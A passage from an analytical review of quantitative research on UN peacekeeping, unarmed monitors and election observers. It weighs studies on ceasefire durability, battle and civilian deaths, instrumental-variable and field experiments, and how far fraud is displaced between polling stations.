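This null result covers all kinds of UN involvement, including debates, resolutions, fact-finding and mediation as well as missions on the ground. If one involvement in five included a mission, missions cut the risk of renewed conflict by 85%, and the other involvements did nothing, the average reduction would be only 17%, which a modest sample could easily miss. Fortna also objects that Diehl and his colleagues held the level of UN involvement constant in their model, even though they wanted to measure its effect.

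Suzanne Werner found in a 1999 study that war was more likely to resume when third parties enforced the settlement, including through peacekeeping. She warned that this link could be spurious, because third parties may choose to guarantee the most precarious settlements. Her data cover 1816 to 1992, and about three quarters of that period came before the first UN peacekeeping mission in 1948.

The studies disagree mainly because they measured different things and adjusted for different factors. Fortna's design is better for judging monitors because she examines missions separately and covers only the period in which they existed. But her raw figures point in the same direction as Werner's finding and change sign only after adjustment, so her result depends on her choice of adjustments.

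### Civil wars

Research on civil wars has more cases to work with. In her book *Committing to Peace*, Walter reports that only a third of negotiations to end civil wars between 1940 and 1992 led to a settlement that the parties carried out. As in her earlier article, she attributes success to outside help, but here she counts any third party that stepped in to "enforce or verify" the transition. This groups enforcement with verification, so her result can't show whether verification alone would have been enough.

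Early statistical studies of peacekeeping after civil wars had mixed results. Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis found in 2000 that UN operations made a positive difference, and the evidence was strong for missions that also rebuilt institutions and supervised elections. Amitabh Dubey found no significant effect on how long peace lasted.

In her 2004 article on civil wars, Fortna used the same approach as in her work on wars between states, first examining where peacekeepers go and then adjusting for it. She found that they significantly prolonged peace after the Cold War. Part of the disagreement comes from definitions, since Doyle and Sambanis counted a success only if the country also had a reasonably stable political order, while Fortna looked only at whether the fighting resumed.

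Statistical adjustment becomes less reliable as the groups being compared become more different. If nearly all the ceasefires with missions followed long and bloody wars and nearly all those without followed short ones, researchers have to extrapolate how a long war would have turned out without a mission, and the result depends on the formula they chose. Gary King and Langche Zeng made this criticism in 2007, using Doyle and Sambanis's data as an example.

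Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti responded in 2008 with a technique called matching. For each conflict in which the UN intervened, the researcher looks for a similar one in which it did not, comparing features such as the number of deaths and the length of the war. The researcher drops conflicts with no close counterpart. This makes the comparison rely less on a formula, but it covers fewer cases, and its results may not apply to the unusual ones that were dropped.

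Gilligan and Sergenti matched similar conflicts since the end of the Cold War and found that peace lasted longer when the UN intervened after a civil war had ended. They found no comparable success when it intervened during a war to shorten it. The matched comparison is good evidence that the benefit after civil wars does not come merely from comparing unlike conflicts. But matching can only use recorded characteristics, and two wars with the same death toll may have leaders with quite different plans.

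### Agreements with third-party verification

Most peacekeeping studies look at whether a mission was present. The Peace Accords Matrix, a database at the University of Notre Dame, records what each civil war peace agreement provided for and how much of it the parties carried out, so it should allow a more direct test of verification.

The most quoted result comes from an article about a possible settlement in Ukraine. Quaranto, Echavarria Alvarez and colleagues (2025) write that safeguards such as third-party monitoring and verification can raise the success rate of peace agreements "by more than 29%", where success means no return to fighting within five years. They do not name a study behind the figure or say what it is a percentage of.

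Stowe reports in *International partners boost peace agreement success, Notre Dame study finds* that nearly four in ten peace agreements of the past 50 years failed within five years, which implies a success rate of about 60%. A 29% increase would raise that rate to about 77%, while an increase of 29 percentage points would raise it to about 89%.

The figure may also describe more than verification, because Matrix researchers use "built-in safeguards" to mean verification, procedures for settling disputes, and temporary power-sharing. Power-sharing seems to help by itself. *Why Peace Endures* (Caplan and Hoeffler, 2017) cites a study by Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie which found that settlements promising power-sharing were more likely to last.

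*Liberal Peace Implementation and the Durability of Post-war Peace* used Matrix data to follow 34 comprehensive peace agreements signed since the Cold War for up to ten years each. The signatories returned to armed conflict in 10 cases. The study found that peace lasted longer where the UN sent peacekeepers, but that verification mechanisms by themselves did not prolong it.

This is weak evidence against verification, however, because with ten failures only a very large effect would show up reliably. The term "verification mechanism" can also cover anything from a well-staffed mission to a committee that seldom meets.

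More recently, Madhav Joshi, a Matrix researcher, tracked from December 2016 to April 2023 how 578 commitments in the 2016 peace accord between Colombia's government and the FARC rebels were carried out. Stowe reports that the parties carried out more of a commitment when international partners supported it, and more still when the support was deeper. Joshi argues that the partners made stalling embarrassing, and that this is why Iván Duque, who won the presidency in 2018 by campaigning against the accord, could not abandon it.

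Comparing commitments holds the country, the government and the war constant. Partners may prefer commitments that are already going well, which would exaggerate the partners' influence, although Joshi found that they supported the parts most at risk. He also measures whether a government delivers promised reforms, and a president who is slow to deliver rural reform faces different temptations from one who is planning an attack.

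### What researchers agree on and what they dispute

Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020) review the evidence in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* and conclude that numerous studies have found a strong association between peacekeepers and lower violence, despite well-known problems with the missions. They want research to move on from whether peacekeeping works to how, when and why it does. The journalist Ratner, summarizing the review in *Peacekeeping Work*, highlights scholars' agreement that peacekeepers reduce violence against civilians.

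Two of the three reviewers produced some of the main findings under review, so they are not neutral judges. Still, research groups using different data and methods have found the same association, and Gilligan and Sergenti found it with a method meant to expose weaknesses in earlier work. The consensus is mostly about UN missions in civil wars, and many of those missions had thousands of troops. Fortna's 26 cases remain the main statistical evidence on unarmed monitors between states.

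Researchers still dispute whether missions help the parties settle the underlying conflict. Michael Greig and Paul Diehl found in 2005 that negotiations and mediation were less likely where peacekeepers were present, and less likely to produce a settlement when they took place. Di Salvatore and Ruggeri describe this as a strong side effect that harms long-term resolution. One explanation is that the parties are no longer under pressure to compromise once the front line is quiet.

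Fortna's main counterexample is the Sinai, where UN troops kept Egypt and Israel apart after 1973 while the two governments negotiated the peace treaty they signed in 1979. Jacob Kathman and Michelle Benson later found that civil wars reached negotiated settlements sooner when the UN deployed more troops. Greig and Diehl's result may reflect selection bias, since the conflicts that attract peacekeepers are often the hardest to settle.

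### What comparing ceasefires cannot show

None of these studies can observe what the parties intended, and a mission between states needs their consent, which governments that want peace are more likely to give. This could make missions look effective even if they had no effect. Suppose 50 of 100 ceasefires are between governments that want peace, with a 2% risk of war in the first year, and the other 50 involve a government waiting to attack, with a 30% risk. If there are 50 missions and 45 go to the peaceful group, the average risk is 4.8% with a mission and 27.2% without one. That is a reduction of 82%, about what Fortna found for monitors.

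The sorting in this example is extreme. Fortna found that missions tend to go to difficult cases, at least by the measures available to her, and some governments accept monitors only because allies insist. Even so, the example shows how much her estimate depends on the assumption that the parties' intentions are not strongly related to the presence of a mission once everything measurable is held constant. She looked for a way to model where missions go and how long peace lasts together, but could find no factor that affected the first without also affecting the second. Later researchers have looked for such factors and for natural experiments.

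The timing of withdrawals can also make missions look more effective than they are. Fortna's data include when peacekeepers leave, so if a government expels a mission because it is preparing for war, the war may count as one that began without peacekeepers, even though the mission failed to prevent it.

Her study also counts only new wars, which are much rarer than violations. The 1987 fighting between Ethiopia and Somalia, which killed about 300 people, was too small to count as a war. The Golan Heights mission, however, counts as a failure because Israel and Syria fought in Lebanon in 1982, although the ceasefire line the peacekeepers were watching stayed quiet. This kind of study cannot show whether monitors reduced small or secret breaches.

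The statistical analysis also cannot separate deterrence from the other things a mission does. Fortna studied individual cases to do that, and found little evidence that fear of publicity held governments back, partly because the UN avoided blaming either side during the Cold War. She found stronger evidence that missions reassured both sides, and fairly clear evidence that they kept skirmishes from growing.

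## Statistical studies of which missions reduce violence

Fortna had too few ceasefires to show whether armed forces do better than unarmed monitors. Researchers who study civil wars in Africa have much more data. The UN publishes the number of troops, police officers and military observers in each mission, and conflict databases record the deaths from battles and other killings. Researchers can use these figures to compare large missions with small ones, and armed staff with unarmed staff. Most of the wars are still going on, so these studies usually measure success by how many people die each month, not by how long peace lasts.

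### Troops, police and observers

Hultman, Kathman and Shannon, in *UN Peacekeeping and Violence in Civil Wars*, summarise their 2014 study of all civil wars in Africa from 1992 to 2011. Each observation is one government and one rebel group in one month, so a government fighting three groups appears three times each month. They compared the number of battle deaths in each observation with the numbers of UN troops, police and observers.

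With no UN troops, fighting between a government and one rebel group caused an average of almost 22 battle deaths a month, compared with about six when 10,000 troops were present. About five rebel groups were active in the average month with a mission present, so 16 fewer deaths per pair would mean about 80 fewer deaths a month in the whole war. The study found no similar reduction for police or observers. Its explanation is that troops are usually on the front line, where they separate the two sides, while police mostly work behind it.

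Schumann and Bara (2023), in *A New Era*, retested the result with data on 54 African conflicts from 1993 to 2018. They counted deaths for each conflict as a whole and adjusted for troops sent by other organisations. Almost half of their monthly observations had no battle deaths, while one had nearly 10,000. They therefore used a negative binomial model, a standard method for counts that vary this much. In this model, each additional thousand troops changes the expected number of deaths by a fixed percentage.

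Their coefficient was −0.04 per thousand UN troops, so each additional thousand reduces expected deaths by about 4% (e^−0.04 ≈ 0.96). The two figures from the 2014 study imply a coefficient of about −0.13, or a 12% reduction per thousand, if deaths follow the same exponential curve.

| UN troops | Battle deaths a month, per government and rebel pair (1992–2011) | Battle deaths a month, per conflict (1993–2018) |
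|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 60 |
| 5,000 | 11 | 49 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 40 |
| 17,000 | 2 | 30 |

In the middle column, the figures for 5,000 and 17,000 troops come from that curve, and the one for 17,000 is an extrapolation. Both studies find that sending troops reduces deaths, but they differ on the size of the effect. Sending 10,000 troops cuts deaths by 73% in the first study and by a third in the second.

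Schumann and Bara also tried three ways of reducing selection bias. They looked only at conflicts with peacekeepers, they matched conflicts with similar ones that had none, and they compared each conflict with itself over time. The coefficients were −0.06, −0.03 and −0.03, which correspond to reductions of 45%, 26% and 26% for 10,000 troops. The first was only marginally significant. None of the methods can adjust for unrecorded changes within a conflict. If governments are more willing to send troops once a war has begun to calm down, for example, the estimated effect of the troops will include a decline that was already happening.

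An earlier study of violence against civilians found a worse result for observers. *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War* (Hultman, Kathman and Shannon, 2013) compared monthly figures for UN personnel and civilian deaths in African conflicts from 1991 to 2008. More civilians were killed when there were more observers. Governments and rebels both killed fewer civilians when there were more troops or more police. Police reduced killings more than ten times as much as troops did, according to *The Effectiveness of Peacekeeping during Civil War* (Blocq, 2014).

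Blocq notes that the 2014 study had mixed results on how observers affect battle deaths. More observers significantly increased deaths in some of its models and significantly reduced them in others, so its estimates are poor evidence for either effect.

### Why observers can look ineffective

Missions have few observers, so even a useful group of them would be hard to detect in these data. If each of 200 observers reduced battle deaths as much as a soldier does in the 2014 study, together they would cut deaths by about 2.6%, from 22 a month to 21.4. That drop is too small to detect when the monthly toll ranges from zero to thousands. For 200 observers to have the effect of 10,000 soldiers, each would have to reduce deaths as much as 50 soldiers do.

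The number of observers also tends to rise and fall with the number of troops they serve beside. To separate the effects of the two, a statistical model has to compare missions that have similar numbers of troops but different numbers of observers. Such missions may be few and unusual, which could explain why the estimated effect of observers changes sign from one model to another.

In the middle of a civil war, there may also be no ceasefire for observers to watch. Battle deaths are a reasonable measure for troops who stand between two armies, but they are less suitable for observers, whose job is to establish who broke an agreement.

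The positive link between unarmed observers and civilian killings needs a different explanation. Armed groups may take the arrival of observers as a sign that foreign governments do not care enough to send soldiers, and feel free to kill. If so, the observers do some harm. Governments may also send only observers to wars they consider too dangerous for troops, in which case the killing would have been just as bad without the observers.

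Observers may also make killings more likely to be reported, which could affect comparisons between places with and without them. Blocq examines when violence against civilians gets reported. If 100 people die in a district whether or not observers are there, but 60 deaths are reported without observers and 80 with them, the database will show a third more killings where there are observers.

These points explain how a useful observer mission could look useless or harmful, but they are not evidence that observers reduce violence in civil wars. Newer data do not help much, because the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which supplies the figures for non-UN missions, stopped counting troops and observers separately in 2015. Schumann and Bara therefore had to combine them.

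### Whether force does the work

Peacekeeping troops can reduce deaths without deterring anyone, by blocking the road between two armies or by calming people down. Studies that count troops cannot separate these effects from deterrence, but comparing the UN with other peacekeepers helps a little.

Regional bodies such as the African Union, coalitions of states, and single countries such as France also send missions, and these are more willing to fight than UN missions. Schumann and Bara found that each additional thousand non-UN troops was associated with about 6% more battle deaths in a matched comparison, and about 4% more when they compared each conflict with itself over time. The total number of troops from all organisations had no significant effect. This suggests that military strength is not what matters, since non-UN missions would then reduce battle deaths at least as much as UN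 missions do.

They suggest that the UN does better because it has more ways to influence fighters. They borrow a classification from the political scientist Lise Morjé Howard, who distinguishes persuasion, inducement (offering material benefits) and coercion. In June 2016, for example, an armed group surrounded police officers in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. UN troops helped contain the violence by mediating, and the group released the officers a few days later.

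Howard thinks peacekeeping works best through persuasion and inducement, according to UN News' *Does UN Peacekeeping work?* (2022). She describes peacekeepers in southern Lebanon who patrol on foot, visit markets, talk to imams and set up medical clinics. These peacekeepers also learn a lot about the area, so monitoring and persuasion are hard to separate in practice.

UN and non-UN missions seem to work better together. Schumann and Bara estimate that the UN alone needs about 21,000 troops to halve battle deaths, which is more than it usually sends, but only about a third as many when a non-UN mission is in the same country. Non-UN troops also begin to reduce deaths once the UN has more than about 10,000 soldiers there. The finding about UN troops held up well when Schumann and Bara changed their method, but the finding about non-UN troops became less certain in some versions.

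Non-UN missions may have worse figures because they are sent to emergencies. If France or the African Union sends troops when a war is at its worst, deaths will be high after they arrive even if the troops help. Schumann and Bara doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the UN enters conflicts that are more violent on average and still has a better record.

However, the political support behind UN missions could account for their record. The UN cannot send a mission unless the five permanent members of the Security Council allow it, and their agreement often brings aid and negotiations too. A large UN force may therefore be partly a sign that powerful governments want the war to end.

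### Incentives, mandates and money

Some researchers measure what a mission may do or offer, rather than how many soldiers it has. In *How Does International Intervention Work to Secure Peace Settlements After Civil Conflicts?*, Matanock and Lichtenheld (2022) studied UN-led missions from 1989 to 2012 and recorded whether each had authority to use military coercion and whether it used conditional incentives, meaning political, economic or legal benefits that depend on a party's compliance with the peace process.

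War was less likely to return where missions used conditional incentives, whether or not the mission also had authority to use force. This held after the researchers adjusted for recorded differences between easy and hard cases. They also found that missions seldom used military coercion, and they conclude that it is not necessary for keeping the peace.

Two of the documents they cite illustrate such incentives. A 1992 US State Department record has the heading "FMLN Legalization – Contingent on Demobilization". The FMLN, the rebel movement in El Salvador, could become a legal political party only if it gave up its army. A 2006 BBC report covers a UN threat of sanctions against anyone who obstructed the peace process in Côte d'Ivoire.

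Making aid or legal status conditional on compliance can deter violations, as in the inspection game, without peacekeepers having to use force. It also gives a clear role to monitors, who must judge whether each party has complied before the aid or legal status is granted.

The evidence has the usual weakness that donors may offer conditional aid mainly where they already expect the parties to cooperate. The finding concerns countries where a war has ended, so it does not contradict the 2014 study, in which armed troops reduced deaths during the fighting.

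In *U.N. Peacekeeping Really Can Be Effective*, Hegre, Hultman and Nygård (2018) found that the UN reduces conflict mainly through ambitious missions with a mandate to change the situation, and much less through missions that only maintain the status quo.

"Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations" (Hegre, Hultman and Nygård, 2019) uses a statistical model trained on conflicts from 1960 to 2013 to simulate 2001 to 2013 under different UN policies. The simulation combines effects that earlier studies had measured one at a time. Missions reduce the violence in a war, shorten the war, lengthen the peace afterwards and keep the conflict from spreading to neighbouring countries. These effects build on each other, because a war that has become less violent is easier to end a few years later, and a country at peace has no war to spread to its neighbours.

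"Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of Peace Operations" estimates that if the UN had stopped all peacekeeping in 2001, three or four more countries would have been in a major conflict in 2013. If the UN had instead sent missions with strong mandates and large budgets to most conflicts, the number of major conflicts in 2013 would have fallen from six to two or three. This policy would have prevented about 150,000 battle deaths from 2001 to 2013 compared with no peacekeeping. It would have cost about 17 billion dollars a year, roughly twice what the UN was spending.

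The UN has since moved in the other direction, approving a budget of 5.38 billion dollars for 2025–2026, according to *UN’s global peacekeeping missions face sharp decline amid funding crisis*, which reports figures from SIPRI. That is less than a third of the simulated budget.

The simulation assumes that peacekeepers would have done as well in the wars that never received them as in the wars that did. The six major conflicts of 2013 included Afghanistan and Syria, where the Security Council could not agree on a mission. A large UN force probably could not have entered either country with the parties' consent and achieved results similar to those in Sierra Leone. The estimate for ending all peacekeeping in 2001 is more believable, because it removes missions from places where they went.

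Hegre and colleagues seem to disagree with Matanock and Lichtenheld mostly because the two studies classify missions differently. Hegre and colleagues count two types of mission as ambitious: enforcement missions, which may use force against armed groups, and multidimensional missions, which organise elections, rebuild the economy, and reform the police, army and courts. Multidimensional missions can offer many of the benefits that Matanock and Lichtenheld call conditional incentives, so their success is not evidence that force reduces violence.

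A "strong mandate" is a difficult variable to interpret because missions that have one often also have more staff, more money and more attention from powerful governments. The mandate also covers only what a mission is allowed to do, which can be very different from what its soldiers do when an armed group arrives.

### Rebels and governments

Rebels and governments have different reasons to fear a mission. Troops can arrest rebels, disarm them or hold the town they want. A government has a larger army, but it is more exposed to audience costs because it needs loans, trade and diplomatic support.

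In a 2019 study, Hanne Fjelde, Lisa Hultman and Desirée Nilsson compared places in Africa with and without UN peacekeepers. They found that peacekeepers protected civilians from rebels but did much less to protect them from governments. The researchers suggest that rebels respond to the military pressure that peacekeepers apply locally, while governments respond to political pressure, which applies to the whole country.

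In that case, a government would face roughly the same political consequences whether it killed people near a UN base or far from one, so comparing local areas could miss the effect. In a natural experiment, Allison Carnegie and Christoph Mikulaschek also found that peacekeepers protected civilians from rebels but not from governments.

Studies of whole conflicts have more complicated results. Corinne Bara and Lisa Hultman compared UN and regional missions in 2020. Wukki Kim and Todd Sandler published two studies in 2022, one on four types of non-UN mission and the other on how the UN compares with other organisations. *Do non-UN peacekeeping operations work in conjunction with UN peacekeeping troops* (Kim, Chae and Sandler, 2025) examines whether UN troops protect civilians better when a non-UN force is also in the country. In the table, "no" means the researchers found no reliable reduction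 in killings of civilians.

| Study | Missions | Fewer killings by rebels | Fewer killings by governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hultman and colleagues, 2013 | UN troops and police | Yes | Yes |
| Fjelde and colleagues, 2019 | UN missions, by local area | Yes | No |
| Bara and Hultman, 2020 | UN missions | Yes | Yes |
| Bara and Hultman, 2020 | Regional missions | No | Yes |
| Kim and Sandler, 2022 | Non-UN observer and traditional peacekeeping missions | No | Yes |
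| Kim and Sandler, 2022 | Non-UN peacebuilding and enforcement missions | Yes | Yes |
| Kim and Sandler, 2022 | UN missions | Yes | No |
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | UN troops alongside a non-UN force | No | Yes |

The studies agree that UN missions restrain rebels but disagree about whether the missions also restrain governments. Non-UN missions show nearly the reverse pattern. So the claim that peacekeepers deter rebels but not governments holds mainly for the UN, and only in some studies.

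The table's most interesting result for unarmed monitors is that non-UN observer missions reduced killings by governments but not by rebels. This is what one would expect if observers influence behavior through publicity. But it is a single result, and a government that agrees to host observers may already have decided to behave better.

The 2025 study also found a puzzling pattern in African conflicts with a UN mission between 2000 and 2020. More UN troops were associated with more killings by the government when the UN was alone, but with fewer when a non-UN force was also present. Only forces from outside Africa, such as French or NATO troops, significantly improved the UN's record. Kim and colleagues attribute this to those forces' better training and equipment.

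They also suggest a political reason, which is that two missions with international backing can put more pressure on a host government than one can. Rebels are less likely to care, since they generally do not accept international authority.

The estimated size of this effect depends heavily on the method. When an outside force such as the French is also present, increasing UN troops from about 3,000 to 11,000 reduces government killings by 0.6 deaths a month in the main analysis and by 8.7 in the matched comparison. It is reasonable to believe that the partnership helps, but the estimates differ too much to support a specific figure.

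### Missions that had no effect, and what happens after they leave

Stefano Costalli's 2014 study of Bosnia found that UN peacekeepers had no effect on the killing of civilians, and William Nomikos and colleagues reported the same for Mali in 2023. The UN had few troops in Bosnia, and their mandate was limited.

Others have found that peacekeepers can make violence worse. In many recent missions, troops help the host government fight insurgents. Jessica Di Salvatore, Andrea Ruggeri and Sara Polo argued in 2022 that rebels who lose ground in this way may turn to attacking civilians instead. This is a form of displacement, in which an armed group switches to another kind of violence because the mission has made the first kind harder.

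Where peacekeepers are within a country also matters a lot. *Being Present Where It Counts* (2025), by the International Peace Institute (IPI), a think tank, concludes from the quantitative research that the presence of soldiers is one of the main factors in how well a mission protects civilians. A country with 10,000 peacekeeping troops may therefore still have districts with no protection.

Unarmed staff can sometimes reduce local violence too. *Peacekeepers Without Helmets* (Duursma and Smidt, 2024) describes how missions now employ more civilians to make peace between communities. In a 2021 study of Darfur, in western Sudan, Allard Duursma found that pauses in fighting lasted significantly longer when UN staff mediated after an armed clash. Hannah Smidt found in 2020 that meetings organised by the UN mission in Côte d'Ivoire reduced violence between communities. The 2020 and 2021 studies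 each cover one country and mostly small-scale fighting.

Few researchers have followed places for long after peacekeepers arrive. *In Search of Lost Peace* (Zeng, 2025) divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres wide and traced conflict in each from 1994 to 2020. Of the 2,924 squares that had fatal conflict or peacekeepers at some point, 516 had peacekeepers for at least a year. These were more dangerous places, typically with a 19% chance of a deadly incident in a given year, compared with 6% in squares that never had peacekeepers.

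To allow for this, Zeng used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a square after peacekeepers arrive with the change over the same period in squares without them. The squares compared are in the same country and year, so a national peace deal or a new government cannot explain the result unless it affected some areas more than others.

Peacekeepers made conflict less likely, and this effect lasted. They also reduced deaths at first, but deaths rose in the long run, after the peacekeepers had withdrawn. Deaths can rise even when conflict becomes less likely, if the fighting that does occur kills more people. Suppose a square has a 20% chance of fighting each year and ten people die when it happens, an average of two deaths a year. If the chance falls to 10% but the fighting then kills 30 people, the average rises to three.

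Zeng takes the contrast as a sign that peacekeepers can discourage armed groups from starting a fight but can do little once it has begun, because their rules limit the use of force. The study also finds that an offensive UN troops launched in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2013 reduced deaths in fighting between armed groups but did little to protect civilians or bring lasting peace.

Deaths may have risen after withdrawal because the peacekeepers had been holding back violence without resolving the conflict. Alternatively, the UN may have left because the situation was deteriorating or the government wanted it gone. Zeng notes that decisions to withdraw often depend on funding and international politics, and in those cases it is easier to attribute the later deaths to the withdrawal.

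The study records only whether peacekeepers were present, so a square with a handful of observers counts the same as one with a thousand soldiers. It therefore cannot show which kind of mission has the longer-lasting effect.

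## Natural and field experiments on outside observers

The studies so far compare places where the UN chose to send people with places where it did not, and the reasons for those choices could also explain the differences in outcomes. Random assignment avoids this problem. If a researcher randomly picks which of 1,000 polling stations get an observer, the two groups should be alike on average in wealth, politics and everything else, including things nobody recorded. Any difference in fraud too large to be chance must then come from the observers.

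Governments don't assign peacekeepers to wars at random, so researchers have looked for political accidents that made deployment close to random, or have run small experiments with people who live alongside peacekeepers. The most useful evidence on unarmed monitors comes from elections, because organisations sometimes send observers to randomly chosen polling stations.

### Rotating seats on the Security Council

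*The Promise of Peacekeeping* (Carnegie and Mikulaschek, 2020) studies civil wars using the rotation of some of Africa's seats on the UN Security Council between regions. Central and North Africa, for example, take turns holding one seat. A country at war in Central Africa therefore has a neighbour on the Council in some years and not in others, and the timing does not depend on how the war is going. The paper finds that states with more power on the Council get more peacekeepers sent to the places they care about, and that these peacekeepers help protect civilians from rebels but not from governments.

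The Council seat serves as an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects the number of civilians killed only by changing the number of peacekeepers. The estimate uses only the differences in peacekeeper numbers that come from whose turn it is to hold the seat, which avoids the selection bias in plain comparisons.

The appendix to *The Promise of Peacekeeping* covers 2,894 months of civil conflict in 22 African countries between 1989 and 2014. When a region held a seat on the UN Security Council, missions in its wars had about 603 more personnel, and the estimates imply that about 29.5 fewer civilians died in those wars each month. If the seat affected deaths only through the extra peacekeepers, 1,000 peacekeepers would prevent about 49 deaths a month (29.5 divided by 603, times 1,000). Using the Council's presidency, which passes to a different member each month, as the instrument instead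 gives an estimate of 34, and using both instruments together gives 44.

An ordinary regression, which doesn't account for why peacekeepers go where they do, gives an estimate of only 10 fewer deaths per thousand peacekeepers, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Selection bias could explain why the estimate is so small, if the UN sends more peacekeepers to worse wars.

The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The average month in the data had 45 civilian deaths, so 1,000 peacekeepers could not have prevented 49 in a typical month. The estimate depends heavily on a few terrible months and one country. The Democratic Republic of the Congo accounts for 42% of the deaths, and without it the estimate falls to between 14 and 22 deaths prevented per thousand peacekeepers. The instruments are also fairly weak, meaning the seat and the presidency do not change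 the size of missions very much. Researchers often want a test statistic of at least 10 before they trust an instrument. The seat scores 15 and the presidency 8, but they score only 6 and 3 in a version that adjusts for time more coarsely.

The method assumes that a Council seat affects civilian deaths only by bringing more peacekeepers. That could be false if a region's representative also used the seat to arrange peace talks, aid or sanctions. Carnegie and Mikulaschek found that neither the seat nor the presidency had a reliable effect on UN sanctions, mediation, foreign aid or the presence of foreign troops. Their tests can't cover private pressure, though. While Cameroon sat on the Council in 2002, Central African governments held a summit where the presidents of Congo and Rwanda met, and the two countries agreed on peace terms the next month. If a seat makes a region's diplomats work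 harder to arrange such meetings, the estimated effect of peacekeepers includes some of the diplomats' success.

The personnel figures combine troops, police and observers, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of observers. A case study in the same appendix suggests that a handful of observers could do little in a war. Between 1999 and April 2003, fewer than ten UN observers covered Ituri, a Congolese district with four million inhabitants. About 700 Uruguayan soldiers who arrived that spring did little better, because the militias vastly outnumbered them. By November the UN had 4,500 troops there, with attack helicopters. Militias attacked UN staff twenty times in two months, and the UN responded with more patrols, checkpoints and searches. Carnegie and Mikulaschek conclude that the larger force's tactics deterred violence against civilians. The observers failed where the UN had no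 force to act on their reports, so the case is weak evidence about observers whose reports have consequences.

### Games and stories in Mali

*Individual Peace*, Nomikos's chapter in a book on UN peacekeeping, describes two experiments on whether peacekeepers make people more willing to cooperate with another ethnic group. For the first, in early 2016, he recruited 512 people from the outskirts of Mali's capital, Bamako. None of them were Tuareg, the minority whose separatist groups had fought the government.

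Each participant received 1,000 West African francs, about a day's wage, and could send any part of it to a Tuareg partner. The organisers would double whatever the participant sent, and the partner would decide how much to return, so sending money paid off only if the partner was fair. Nomikos randomly divided the participants into three groups. The first played without enforcement. He told the second that two UN peacekeepers in the building would look at both players' contributions and fine anyone 500 francs for giving too little. The third group heard the same about two French soldiers.

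| Group | Average sent, out of 1,000 francs | Share expecting violence in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No peacekeepers | 601 | 42% |
| UN peacekeepers | 797 | 19% |
| French soldiers | 631 | 39% |

Participants sent a third more money when the UN was involved, while French soldiers made no reliable difference. Nomikos attributes the difference to impartiality, since many non-Tuareg Malians think that France favours the Tuareg. Participants in the UN group said they expected to get back 556 francs on average, compared with 452 in the French group.

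Participants could also have sent more to avoid being fined themselves. Fear of a fine cannot be the whole explanation, because the identical French threat barely worked, but they may have thought the UN more likely to carry it out. Nobody paid a fine. As Nomikos explains in another chapter, *Research Design*, he had invented both the peacekeepers and the Tuareg partners, partly for safety, and everyone went home with 1,500 francs. The game is therefore a fairly pure test of deterrence, because participants responded only to a punishment they expected.

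The second experiment, in 2017, presented a story to 874 people in Bamako and in villages in central Mali. In the story, one family flees from bandits, another takes its land and cows, and some members of the first family now want to take them back at gunpoint. Some respondents also heard that two UN or two French peacekeepers had discovered the dispute. The last column of the table gives the share of each group who thought violence was likely.

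Nearly 80% of the people Nomikos surveyed in central Mali said that UN peacekeepers favoured no ethnic group, and fewer than 40% said the same of French soldiers. But in his analysis, this perceived impartiality explains less than a quarter of the difference between the UN and France in the second experiment. Other beliefs about the two forces account for the rest.

Both experiments concern peacekeepers who can punish. In the book's *Introduction*, Nomikos describes patrols that may use force and detain people, and watching disputes is only one of their tasks. The peacekeepers in the story about the cows only find out about the quarrel, which is closer to observation, but people in Mali knew that UN patrols carried guns. The respondents were also guessing what strangers would do, and Nomikos's null result for killings of civilians in Mali suggests that a change in expectations may not extend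 to the armed groups who do most of the killing.

### Observers at polling stations

Election observers watch the voting and the count at polling stations and report on them, but they carry no weapons and cannot fine anyone. In 2003 the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) sent observers to Armenia's presidential election and drew up their routes without regard to how each area was likely to vote. The political scientist Susan Hyde realised that this came close to random assignment, and *The Observer Effect in International Politics* (Hyde 2011) compares the official results from more than 1,700 polling stations with and without observers.

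In the first round, the incumbent's average vote share was about six percentage points lower where observers had been. He finished 0.52 points short of the majority he needed to avoid a second round, so the observers may have caused the runoff, according to a passage from the study quoted by the political science website Good Authority. This is plausible because, if observers lowered his share by six points wherever they went and changed nothing elsewhere, they needed to reach only about 9% of voters to lower his national share by 0.52 points.

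Fraud might not explain the whole gap. *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* raises the possibility that the observers' presence affected the vote indirectly. For example, opposition supporters might feel safer voting when a foreigner is in the room. That would still be a benefit of observation, but not deterrence of ballot stuffing.

In *Experimenting in Democracy Promotion*, Hyde (2010) randomly assigned international observers to locations in Indonesia's 2004 presidential election. Most people regarded the election as democratic, yet the observers had a measurable effect on the number of votes for the incumbent. They may have made officials follow the rules more carefully, which can change a result even when nobody is trying to steal the election. Together, Hyde's two studies are strong evidence that officials, party workers or voters behave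 differently when an outsider watches, but weaker evidence about how much of the difference comes from less cheating.

Observers can also affect behaviour after they leave. *The Effect of Election Observation* uses polling-station results from Ukraine's 2004 presidential election and finds that OSCE observers had an immediate and a lasting effect on domestic political actors.

### Where the cheating goes

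A party that wants extra votes does not need them from any particular polling station, so if an observer turns up at one, the party's agents can go to another. This displacement can make observers look more effective than they are.

Suppose there are 100 polling stations, each with 20 fraudulent votes when nobody is watching, or 2,000 in total. Observers go to half of the stations, chosen at random, and fraud there falls from 20 votes to 8 at each, preventing 600 fraudulent votes. The table shows what happens if none, a third or all of those votes reappear at the other 50 stations.

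| Share of the prevented fraud that moves | Fraud at each watched station | Fraud at each unwatched station | Apparent reduction | Actual reduction overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 20 | 60% | 30% |
| A third | 8 | 24 | 67% | 20% |
| All | 8 | 32 | 75% | 0% |

The apparent reduction in fraud comes from comparing watched polling stations with unwatched ones, as Hyde did in Armenia. It is largest when observers move fraud without reducing the total, because every fraudulent vote they push out of the watched stations turns up in the unwatched ones. Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start, but it does not stop observers at watched stations from affecting fraud at the others.

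To measure displacement, a researcher needs some areas with no observers at all. In the example, stations in those areas would still have 20 fraudulent votes each, so if an unwatched station near the observers had 24, four would have moved there.

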